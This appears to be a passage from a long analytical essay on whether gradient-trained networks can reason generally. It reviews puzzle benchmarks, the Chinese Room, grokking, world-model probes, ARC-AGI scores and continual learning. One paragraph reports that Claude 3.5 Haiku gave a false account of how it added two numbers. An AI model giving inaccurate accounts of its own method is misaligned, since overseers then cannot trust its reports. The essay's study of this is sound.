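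Seeing the position may not be enough. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the latest position, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they mostly avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching a solution, sometimes with as few as four disks. Meyerson's team had also supplied the strategy, and ordinary software divided the work and counted the votes. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can carry out a rule very reliably, but not that it would have found the rule or organised the work itself.

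### Right answers with wrong explanations

Dong, Jamnik and Liò (2026) make a more sweeping claim in their title, *Data-driven Machine Learning Cannot Reach Symbolic-level Logical Reasoning*. They studied syllogisms, such as "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C". Each of the three statements can take one of four forms ("all", "some", "no" or "some are not"), and the terms in the premises can be arranged in four ways. This gives 256 combinations, of which only 24 are valid.

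They tested GPT-5 on all 256, using meaningful words, pairs of words, single letters and long random strings. Its verdict was right in 98% to 100% of cases, but its verdict and explanation were both right in only 90% to 93%. With random strings, all 256 verdicts were right but 25 explanations were wrong. So a model can get every verdict right and still reason incorrectly, or at least explain its reasoning incorrectly.

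Euler Net, a small network that reads syllogisms as pictures of circles, scored 99.8% on data like its training set but only 56% on circles of random sizes and positions. After repeated training on its own mistakes, it reached 97%.

Dong and colleagues argue that more data can never close such gaps, partly because a language model's probabilities for the next word must add up to 100%. From the premises above, both "all A are C" and "some A are C" follow in Aristotle's logic, but the model can't give each a probability of 100%. This limit is real but doesn't matter much, because a model that has to continue a text must pick one conclusion, and either is correct. If someone asks about each conclusion separately, the model can answer "valid" both times.

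Their other main argument about language models is that learning stops once accuracy reaches 100%. But gradient descent reduces loss, and a model that gives each right answer a probability of 60% can be right every time it picks its most likely answer and still have a loss of 0.51 to reduce. Developers can also score explanations, not just verdicts. Dong and colleagues are right that no finite test can prove a network will be correct on every possible input, but this limit of testing doesn't show that training can't produce such a network. Their results do show gaps in two particular systems, one of which is small.

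### The failures that remain

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) repeated Apple's approach with nine puzzles and newer models. GPT-5 Pro did best, solving about 80% of the problems. It solved logical formulas at all six levels of difficulty. But only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level, and just two models solved even the easiest level of Sudoku.

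Utsho and colleagues regard the sudden drops in accuracy as a sign that models rely on pattern matching, but a rule-follower that makes occasional slips would show similar drops. The uneven performance across puzzles is stronger evidence for their view. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest level of Rubik's Cube, yet it failed early on several puzzles with simpler rules. A system with one general ability to follow rules should not vary so much. However, models had to give the whole solution in an exact format, and a formatting mistake counted as a failure.

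The models in these tests all came out in 2025 or earlier, so the results are only weak evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the failures also proved fixable. Varied training removed the "jump twice" failure without any change to the learning rule, and written steps removed much of the trouble with school arithmetic. Newer models solved the three-pair river crossing that earlier models had failed. Models still made mistakes in long exact procedures when they had to write out everything at once, and they still gave wrong explanations for correct answers. The mistakes in long procedures matter less for a system that can write a program or check each move. Wrong explanations are more worrying, because they can go unnoticed as long as the answers are right.

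## Is there a ceiling on understanding?

When a model gives a right answer and a wrong explanation, people often say that it doesn't really understand. Some mean that words have no meaning for it, or that it has no experience of the things it describes. Others mean that it has no accurate internal model of how those things work. Still others mean that it can't explain its method or apply it to a new case.

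A system could lack conscious experience without this affecting its behaviour. If it lacks an internal model, that should eventually show when it has no memorised answer. Failing to apply what it has learned to new problems is itself a failure of performance. Being unable to explain its work matters mainly when somebody has to check it, and most people can't explain the grammar of their own language either.

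### The Chinese Room and the octopus

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against understanding in machines in 1980. He imagined himself in a locked room with a rule book in English and no knowledge of Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and passes out other characters, which turn out to be excellent answers. He reasoned as follows:

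1. The man in the room does what a computer running a program does, which is to handle symbols according to their shapes.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese, however good the answers are.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The usual reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head, and still not understand a word. His critics say this shows only that the man has no access to what the system knows. They also distrust intuitions about a case so unrealistic. If the rules used 100 billion weights for each token, a man doing one multiplication a second would need over 3,000 years per token. Other critics would connect the room to cameras and a robot arm, so that the symbols had causes and effects in the world. Searle replied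 that the cameras would only send in more symbols.

Whoever is right, the argument sets no limit on performance, because its premise is that the room's answers are perfect. A room that could answer any question in Chinese could also prove theorems and design bridges, so it would count as a general reasoner even if nothing in it understood anything.

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model trained only to predict text can't learn meaning from any amount of it, and that its use of language will eventually diverge from that of people who have learned meaning. This claim is riskier because it predicts that the lack of meaning will show in what the model writes. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it, which is usually about something outside language. Understanding an expression therefore requires working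 out the speaker's intention, but the model's training data contains only the expressions.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate desert islands. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other person describes a new coconut catapult, it can only send vague praise. When she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

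The prediction has held up badly. Current chatbots give usable advice about bears and sticks, and they can usually work out what a short program will print, which Bender and Koller thought a model could not learn from the text of programs alone. These successes don't strictly refute the argument, because it applies only to models trained on text alone. Today's leading models also learn from pictures, human feedback and the results of their own actions, and Bender and Koller accept that such data could teach meaning.

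It may not work for text either. Bender and Koller concede that code posted online includes tests that pair a program's inputs with its outputs, but say that a developer would need to equip a learner to recognise them. That seems wrong for next-token prediction. A model trained on a test stating that add(2, 3) equals 5 has to predict the 5, whether or not its developer equipped it to recognise tests. Bender and Koller also risk changing the standard for understanding after a model meets it. They say that if models trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but that one could instead infer that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

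### Adding on a clock

Bender and Koller also say that without meaning the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. A small network trained on addition learned a method other than memorising. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained transformers to add numbers that wrap round, as hours do on a clock, where five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. They used 113 numbers instead of 12. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no built-in information that 5 comes after 4.

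There are 12,769 possible sums on this clock. In a later version of the experiment, *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) trains the network on about 3,830 of them and tests it on the other 8,939. Such networks soon get every training sum right but nearly every new one wrong. Much later, they start getting the new ones right too, which researchers call grokking. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues show a transformer that learned its training examples of division on a 97-hour clock in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to generalise.

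Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network was doing by the end. It treats numbers as angles and adds them by rotation. On an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees, it would add 8 and 7 like this:

1. Turn 8 into a = 240° and 7 into b = 210°, and store the cosine and sine of each. These are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7.
2. Combine them with two identities from school trigonometry:
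   - cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0
   - sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1
3. Give every possible answer c a score of cos(a + b) × cos c + sin(a + b) × sin c, which equals cos(a + b − c). For 3 o'clock, where c is 90°, the score is 1. For 2 and 4 o'clock it is 0.87, and for 9 o'clock it is −1.

The network picks 3, the answer with the highest score. On a 113-hour clock, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from several clock hands that turn at different speeds. Only the right answer scores 1 on every hand. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) puts the number of speeds at three to eight.

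Nanda and colleagues checked their account by deleting parts of this machinery and seeing how the answers changed. They also found that the network had changed gradually, even though its answers improved suddenly. It memorised the training sums, then built the rotation method alongside the memorised answers, and finally removed those answers.

Later work has found the same method elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a network can turn multiplication into addition by writing numbers as powers and adding the exponents. On a 7-hour clock, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which comes to 1. Multiplication had looked much messier because it was analysed with tools suited to addition. These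 networks are all tiny and do only one task, and other training settings can produce different methods for the same sums. But they show that gradient descent can find a compact and correct method that nobody programmed.

### Boards and capitals

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a transformer on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players capture lines of discs on an 8-by-8 board. The lists did not include the state of the board after each move. The researchers then trained small separate networks, called probes, to predict from the transformer's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were highly accurate.

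A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers edited the network's activity to match a different board. Its predictions often changed to suit the edited board, so it was using the information. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that a much simpler probe works if it labels pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the tests to larger language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, and also supports the idea that they learn the board.

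Anthropic's researchers traced something similar in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in 2025. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Activity representing Dallas triggered activity representing Texas, which combined with the idea of a capital to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas activity with California's, the model answered "Sacramento". It had therefore worked in two steps rather than recalling that Dallas goes with Austin. The method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

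The researchers also examined how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the model was asked how it had done this, its reply described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That was a false account of the method it had used, which was reasonable. The model presumably learned to do sums and to describe them from different parts of its training, so a false explanation doesn't show that the underlying reasoning was bad.

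### Orbits without gravity

Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee the internal model a scientist would hope for, though. Kepler predicted the planets' motions with ellipses decades before Newton explained the ellipses with gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravity. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

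They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which should be easy for a network that has learned the law of gravity. In Newton's law the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. From the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems, a program that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance. The predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law all five times.

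A planet's own mass hardly affects its path, so a network given only paths can't easily infer it. To make the test fairer, Vafa and colleagues supplied two known forces from each test system. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and still got nonsense. In a small extra test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly failed to fill in missing forces from ten examples per solar system. Their training data surely covered Newton, but the prompts didn't identify the numbers as forces.

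Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so neighbouring bins started out as unrelated symbols. After 20 billion tokens of training, the network still had only a blurred map of space, which made distances hard to measure. Liu's team supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise in training, so that the network learned to recover from its own errors. They then varied how many past positions the network could see and measured how accurately a probe could read two things from its activity (1 is again a perfect score).

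| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that saw a long record of positions fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, while the one that saw only two worked out the force, as Newton did. Gradient descent trained both, so the learning rule didn't prevent the first from learning gravity. The ellipse-fitting network also predicted orbits better, because a long record is less sensitive to noise, so training a network only to predict orbits does little to favor learning gravity. But a force law still applies to a spacecraft that fires its engine, and an ellipse doesn't. Liu and colleagues suspect that only the Newtonian network would cope with truly unfamiliar cases, but they didn't test this. They also already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions, and no one could have told this to a network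 exploring new physics.

Vafa and colleagues saw a related pattern in Othello. Models often reconstructed a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one, and training had rewarded only legal moves. This partial knowledge was still useful. A transformer trained on moves learned to identify which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same network starting from scratch.

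### Knowing the definition

Language models can also define a concept correctly and then misuse it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But when they had to recognise examples of concepts they had defined correctly, they got about 27% wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong. They also failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce or edit examples. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that they didn't.

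The term "Potemkin understanding" comes from Potemkin villages, which were fake façades. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that an exam can test understanding with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one. If models misunderstand things in other ways, the same exam is a less reliable test of their understanding.

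That warning is fair, but the study didn't test people on the same tasks for comparison. Some tasks were hard, such as spotting psychological biases in online forum posts, and plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would miss it there. The models also differed a lot in consistency. Mancoridis and colleagues had each model produce an example and then judge it in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. So trained networks need not contradict themselves like this, although DeepSeek-R1 applied its definitions about as badly as the others did.

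### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that ordinary gradient training tends to leave networks disorganised inside even when their output is perfect. Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Random changes and visitors' choices eventually produced a network that drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

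The activity of each hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appeared in the early layers, and changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth or make it wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the skull, and the left and right sides didn't match until the final layer, so the network had in effect learned the two halves separately. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation, because knowledge that belongs together is split up and unrelated knowledge is mixed.

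They see hints of the same thing in language models. GPT-3 could add three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but it counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. GPT-4 got both right. It may have learned a single way of adding, or it may just have had a separate way that worked for birds.

A network that draws one picture is very different from a language model, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that all gradient training has this effect. In earlier experiments, networks that evolved towards a fixed target picture were also bloated. The problem may therefore come from aiming directly at a target, whatever method sets the weights. Picbreeder's visitors had no target, and they discovered symmetry long before the skull.

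A follow-up from November 2026 suggests that gradient descent can do better. Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the skull study, train a second network to compress the main network's internal activity. They add a penalty to the main network's loss for activity that is hard to compress, which favours regular patterns. With this penalty, a transformer learned division on the 97-hour clock in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps, not counting the second network's training. Nobody yet knows whether this would help a large language model, but it makes the tangle look more like a result of the loss than of backpropagation.

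### Would a patchwork set a ceiling?

Large models may well have an accurate internal model of some things and only a collection of rough rules for others. Othello illustrates the drawback of relying on many separate rules. Kumar and colleagues cite a rule that other researchers found inside an Othello network: if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule is crude because it ignores the colours of the discs. But one could write an exact rule for each combination of square, direction and number of captured discs, and 960 such rules would cover every possible capture. A network with all 960 would never make a mistake on the standard board, but it would fail on a 10-by-10 board. Someone who knows the general rule, to flip any line of enemy discs caught between two of your own, could play on the larger board immediately.

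A patchwork can therefore be as good as a single rule in the cases that training has covered. But it needs more data, and it fails without warning at the limits of that coverage. Kumar and colleagues think these problems are worst at the frontier of knowledge, where there is little data and where people most want AI to be useful. Mathematical results from 2026 are evidence against a hard ceiling there, since models have now solved problems that no one had been able to solve. But a proof can be checked, so a system can try many bad ideas and keep the one that works. A planner facing a new kind of crisis can't test ideas this way.

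People's knowledge is patchy too. In 1980 the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a curved tube. Many drew a curve, although the ball goes straight and they had presumably thrown and caught balls for years. Physicists overcome such intuitions by writing things down, running experiments and noticing when a prediction fails. A network could do the same if it could detect gaps in its knowledge as it reached them. GPT-4o could identify that its own lines didn't rhyme, but only after someone asked.

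## Can they learn unfamiliar tasks quickly and keep learning?

A system that notices a gap in its knowledge still has to fill it, often from very few examples. The ARC puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 test this ability, and neural networks did poorly on them for five years.

### Three examples and a hidden rule

Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, as Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In one puzzle Willison describes, the solver has to draw a line between single blue squares and turn any coloured rectangle it crosses blue. OpenAI's o3 failed to solve this puzzle in 2024, despite using thousands of dollars of computing.

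No two puzzles have the same rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance. The puzzles all rely on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness. People solve most of them, typically spending a couple of minutes on each.

Gradient training looked like the wrong tool because a network that needs thousands of labelled pictures to learn one category gets perhaps three examples here, and countless rules fit any three examples. The answer also has to be exact. Even a 3-by-3 grid can be filled with ten colours in a billion ways, and an answer with eight of the nine squares right scores zero.

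For a while the scores supported this. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet said that language models had gone from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Specialised systems did better, and *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that a public competition had raised the best score on the hidden puzzles from 33% to 55.5%. Weeks later o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. It had trained on the public practice puzzles, but the test puzzles were new.

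ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, removed the puzzles that a program could solve by trying every simple rule, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. The winner of that year's competition scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). By December, a start-up called Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles by building a harness around OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

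### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small video games. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player isn't told which squares form an object, what the rules are, or what counts as winning, and so has to find out by acting.

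The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt. When the test launched, the formula squared this ratio, so a model that took twice as many actions as the baseline got 25% for the level, and one that took ten times as many got 1%. A low score can therefore mean that a model solved the games inefficiently. The baseline is also demanding, as OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

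Even so, the best model at launch scored only 0.51%. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, went through 160 recordings to see why. The foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that dropped correct ideas or fixed on wrong ones. The models also sometimes understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood how the game worked as a whole.

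GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with another one, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Astra reduced each unfamiliar game to a few logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. (A made-up example would be "K∧D→open", for a door that opens once the player has the key.) Gary Marcus has long said that a general reasoner needs something like this, and Astra's behavior may partly support his view. But nobody built the notation into the network. Gradient training produced a system that invents symbols when it needs them, which is the possibility that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument left open.

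### How much of the score belongs to the harness?

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what the model can remember. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticized two features of the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 squares, so at one character per square the record can hold about 42 grids, and a long game soon exceeds that.

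OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with "compaction", in which the model summarises a conversation that has grown too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

The foundation had chosen a plain harness because it makes models easier to compare and their weaknesses easier to see. It now also publishes results for a second kind, which it calls a provider adapter, that keeps the reasoning in whatever form the developer's own system uses. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the December scores for the newer models in this table. The second figure for Sol is the foundation's rough estimate, which intenex, a Hacker News commenter, quotes from its scorecard.

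| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Scores in both columns rise a lot from Sol to Astra, so the harness can't explain the whole improvement. Raising the effort setting made much less difference once Astra could keep its reasoning. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored above 98% at both settings, presumably because the model no longer had to solve the same problem again every turn.

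OpenAI seems to be right in this dispute, at least about what the network can do. Letting a model keep its own thoughts gives it no information about the game, and a person who forgot every plan after each move would also do badly. The standard score is still useful because it shows how well a model performs when its memory is poor.

Other harnesses supply much more than memory. Zeng and colleagues' Schema makes a model write out each game's mechanism as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games without any change to its weights. When Sol did badly on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which raised the score. The people who told the model how to investigate deserve some of the credit. Astra did nearly as well or better without those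 instructions, on games that were not public.

### The December results

The yearly competition limits entrants to modest hardware with no internet access, so they can't call a leading company's model. The foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the threshold for the grand prize, and that Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but that contest's grand prize remains unclaimed.

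A purely symbolic program can still help here. Case and Danger built one that uses no neural network and searches for short programs that explain the examples. It scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and cost a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the network that won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, which is better than either alone but far below the 2026 winners.

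Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that solving ARC-AGI-3 "the right way", meaning without brute force or training on millions of games, takes the ingredients of human intelligence "on a very small scale". The test games are hidden, so a model can't have memorised them, but a developer could still have trained it on many similar ones. *ARC Prize 2025* had already warned that models reason best in areas their training covered well, and that this can inflate scores even when no test question has leaked. Astra's scores do not rule this out. I would still find it strange to attribute the result to practice alone, when the model works out a game's unknown rules in fewer actions than most people.

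According to Faisal, the foundation thinks leading models can now work through almost any open problem once someone has stated it formally. Its next test, planned for early 2027, will focus on inventing new ideas.

### Learning without changing the weights

Astra's weights did not change during a game. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked competition system whose weights also stayed fixed during games. The system scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard and runs an open model with 176 billion weights. Each agent tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful bits of code into files, which it can consult after the earlier text is gone. Frieder used reinforcement learning to improve the model for one of the chosen entries, but never trained it on the test games.

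A network can learn even while its weights stay fixed. Suppose the prompt contains two examples, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and asks for the answer to 4. One way to find it is to train a one-weight model, output = w × x, on the examples. Starting from w = 0, the gradient of the total squared error is −2 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = −30, so one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w to 3. The model's answer for 4 is then 12.

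The same answer comes from a sum that never mentions w. Multiply each example's output by its input, by the new input and by 0.2, then add:

0.2 × (1 × 4) × 3 + 0.2 × (2 × 4) × 6 = 2.4 + 9.6 = 12

This is a sum of earlier answers, each weighted by how its input compares with the new one, and a simplified attention layer computes sums of this form. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in its prompt, and that small transformers trained on problems like this one learn to do nearly the same thing. Large language models probably also use many other methods, but the example shows how a network can keep learning from its input after backpropagation has set its weights.

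Other ARC systems do change their weights. Several entries in 2024 trained briefly on each new puzzle, making extra examples by rotating, reflecting and recolouring the grids. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trains a small transformer from random weights on the practice puzzles and the examples from the test puzzles together. Training takes an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the model got 44% on the first version of ARC and 7% on the second.

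A more extreme system, CompressARC, trains a new network of about 76,000 weights for each puzzle, using only that puzzle as data, by looking for the most compressed description of the grids. It solved 20% of the first version's public evaluation puzzles. So given a design that suits the puzzles, gradient descent can find some rules from a handful of examples, which people had thought it couldn't do.

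Context can hold only a limited amount of what a model has learned, and a new conversation starts without it unless the harness saves something. Notes help, and a better way of searching them helps more. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's first paper prize for letting a model write code to search a complete record of its observations and actions. But an ARC game ends fairly quickly. Chollet calls what it requires continual learning because each level adds a concept to the earlier ones, but a new employee keeps learning concepts for years, and it is far from clear that anyone can put all of those into notes.

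### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

The alternative is to keep training the weights after release, but that risks catastrophic forgetting, as a tiny network shows. The network computes w1·x1 + w2·x2, and both weights start at zero. The first training example has inputs 1 and 1 and target 2, and gradient descent raises both weights to 1. The second has inputs 1 and 0 and target 3. Because x2 is 0, only w1 changes, rising to 3. The network now outputs 4 instead of 2 for the first example.

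Weights of 3 and −1 satisfy both lessons, and gradient descent would find them if the lessons alternated. It did not find them here because the loss on the second lesson does not include errors on the first. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in 1989, after a network that had learned to add one to other numbers lost that ability while learning to add two.

The standard way to prevent forgetting is to mix old examples with the new ones, which works well if the developer still has the old data and enough compute to train on it again. Another approach limits which weights can change. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, gave a language model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the few slots that a new text used unusually heavily. Ordinary training on new facts lowered the model's score on an older set of questions by 89%. Updating only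 the selected slots lowered it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well.

Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal of MIT found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on demonstrations, even when both teach the new task equally well. They argue that reinforcement learning strengthens some of the answers the model already gives, so it tends to settle on a solution close to the original model. This may be partly why developers can train a model in many stages without wrecking it.

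A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024. They trained one network to tell apart a pair of ImageNet categories, then another pair, and so on through thousands of pairs. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting didn't count against it. Under standard backpropagation, accuracy on new pairs fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

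Part of the cause is that a unit that replaces negative totals with zero may drift until its total is negative for every input. It then always outputs zero, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, and further training on those inputs will not make it active again. Dohare and colleagues also found that the weights kept growing and the remaining units became less varied.

Their remedy, the continual backpropagation that Sutton now hopes to build on, resets a very small share of the units as training goes on:

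1. It gives each unit a usefulness score, which is a running average of the size of its activity times the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with activity 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 scores 0.3. One with activity 2 and weights of 0.01 and 0.02 scores 0.06, so it would go first.
2. It gives the least useful units new random incoming weights.
3. It sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the change doesn't disturb the network's answers.
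4. It protects the new units from replacement for a while, since they need time to become useful.

With these resets, the network stayed able to learn through thousands of pairs. Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent alone cannot sustain learning indefinitely and needs a continual source of randomness. That seems right for plain gradient descent in these experiments. But it is hardly a serious obstacle, since a few random resets fix the problem and backpropagation still does nearly all the training. The networks were small by current standards, and it is not yet known whether leading language models would lose the ability to learn in the same way over years of updates.

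### A hundred million words

Children learn language from far fewer words than models do. A common estimate is that a child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. The main training run of the largest K2 model used 15.1 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 110,000 times as many as the child hears. A good part of the training data was code and mathematics, but excluding it would not close so large a gap.

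Some of the gap exists because developers want models to know law, chemistry and forty programming languages. A model has to read about these subjects to learn them, and a 13-year-old knows none of them. Learning grammar takes far less text. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words. On the organisers' language tests, the best entries in the first year beat models trained on trillions of words, though they went over the same text many times, which no child does.

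In 2024, Brenden Lake's group trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera on one small child's head. Given a word such as "ball", the network picked the right picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a generic network can learn some words from a small part of one child's experience, though a toddler learns them much better and also learns to talk.

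Dario Amodei thinks pre-training corresponds partly to human evolution and partly to a child's learning. If he is right, it would be fair to compare a child with a model that has finished pre-training, and Astra's performance on new games suggests that such a model can learn very quickly.

The main difficulty with this is that evolution can pass on very little information. The human genome holds six billion bits, and the weights of the largest K2 model, at 16 bits each, take up about a thousand times as much space. Evolution can't have stored anything like the contents of a trained model, so if it counts as training, it was mostly training in how to learn.

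Amodei's point therefore holds in a weaker form. Evolution may have taken an enormous number of lives to find a good way to learn, and it would be unfair to expect a network to start with one. But a far more efficient learning procedure than today's does exist, and its starting instructions fit in less than a gigabyte. Nobody yet knows whether those instructions provide a better starting point for gradient descent or a different learning rule.

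## Can training go beyond its data? Reinforcement learning and mathematics

A model that has only learned to predict text may be limited to recombining what people have already written, because its loss is lowest when it predicts what people would write. Many critics think this limit applies to neural networks in general, however much text they learn from, but the argument is less convincing for a network that learns from the results of its own attempts.

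An early counterexample came from chess. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned the game from its rules alone, without any human games. Its network looked at a position, gave each legal move a probability, and estimated who would win. AlphaZero then improved by repeating three steps:

1. A search program followed the most promising moves several turns ahead, using the network's estimates to judge where they led.
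2. AlphaZero chose its moves from the results of this search and played whole games against itself.
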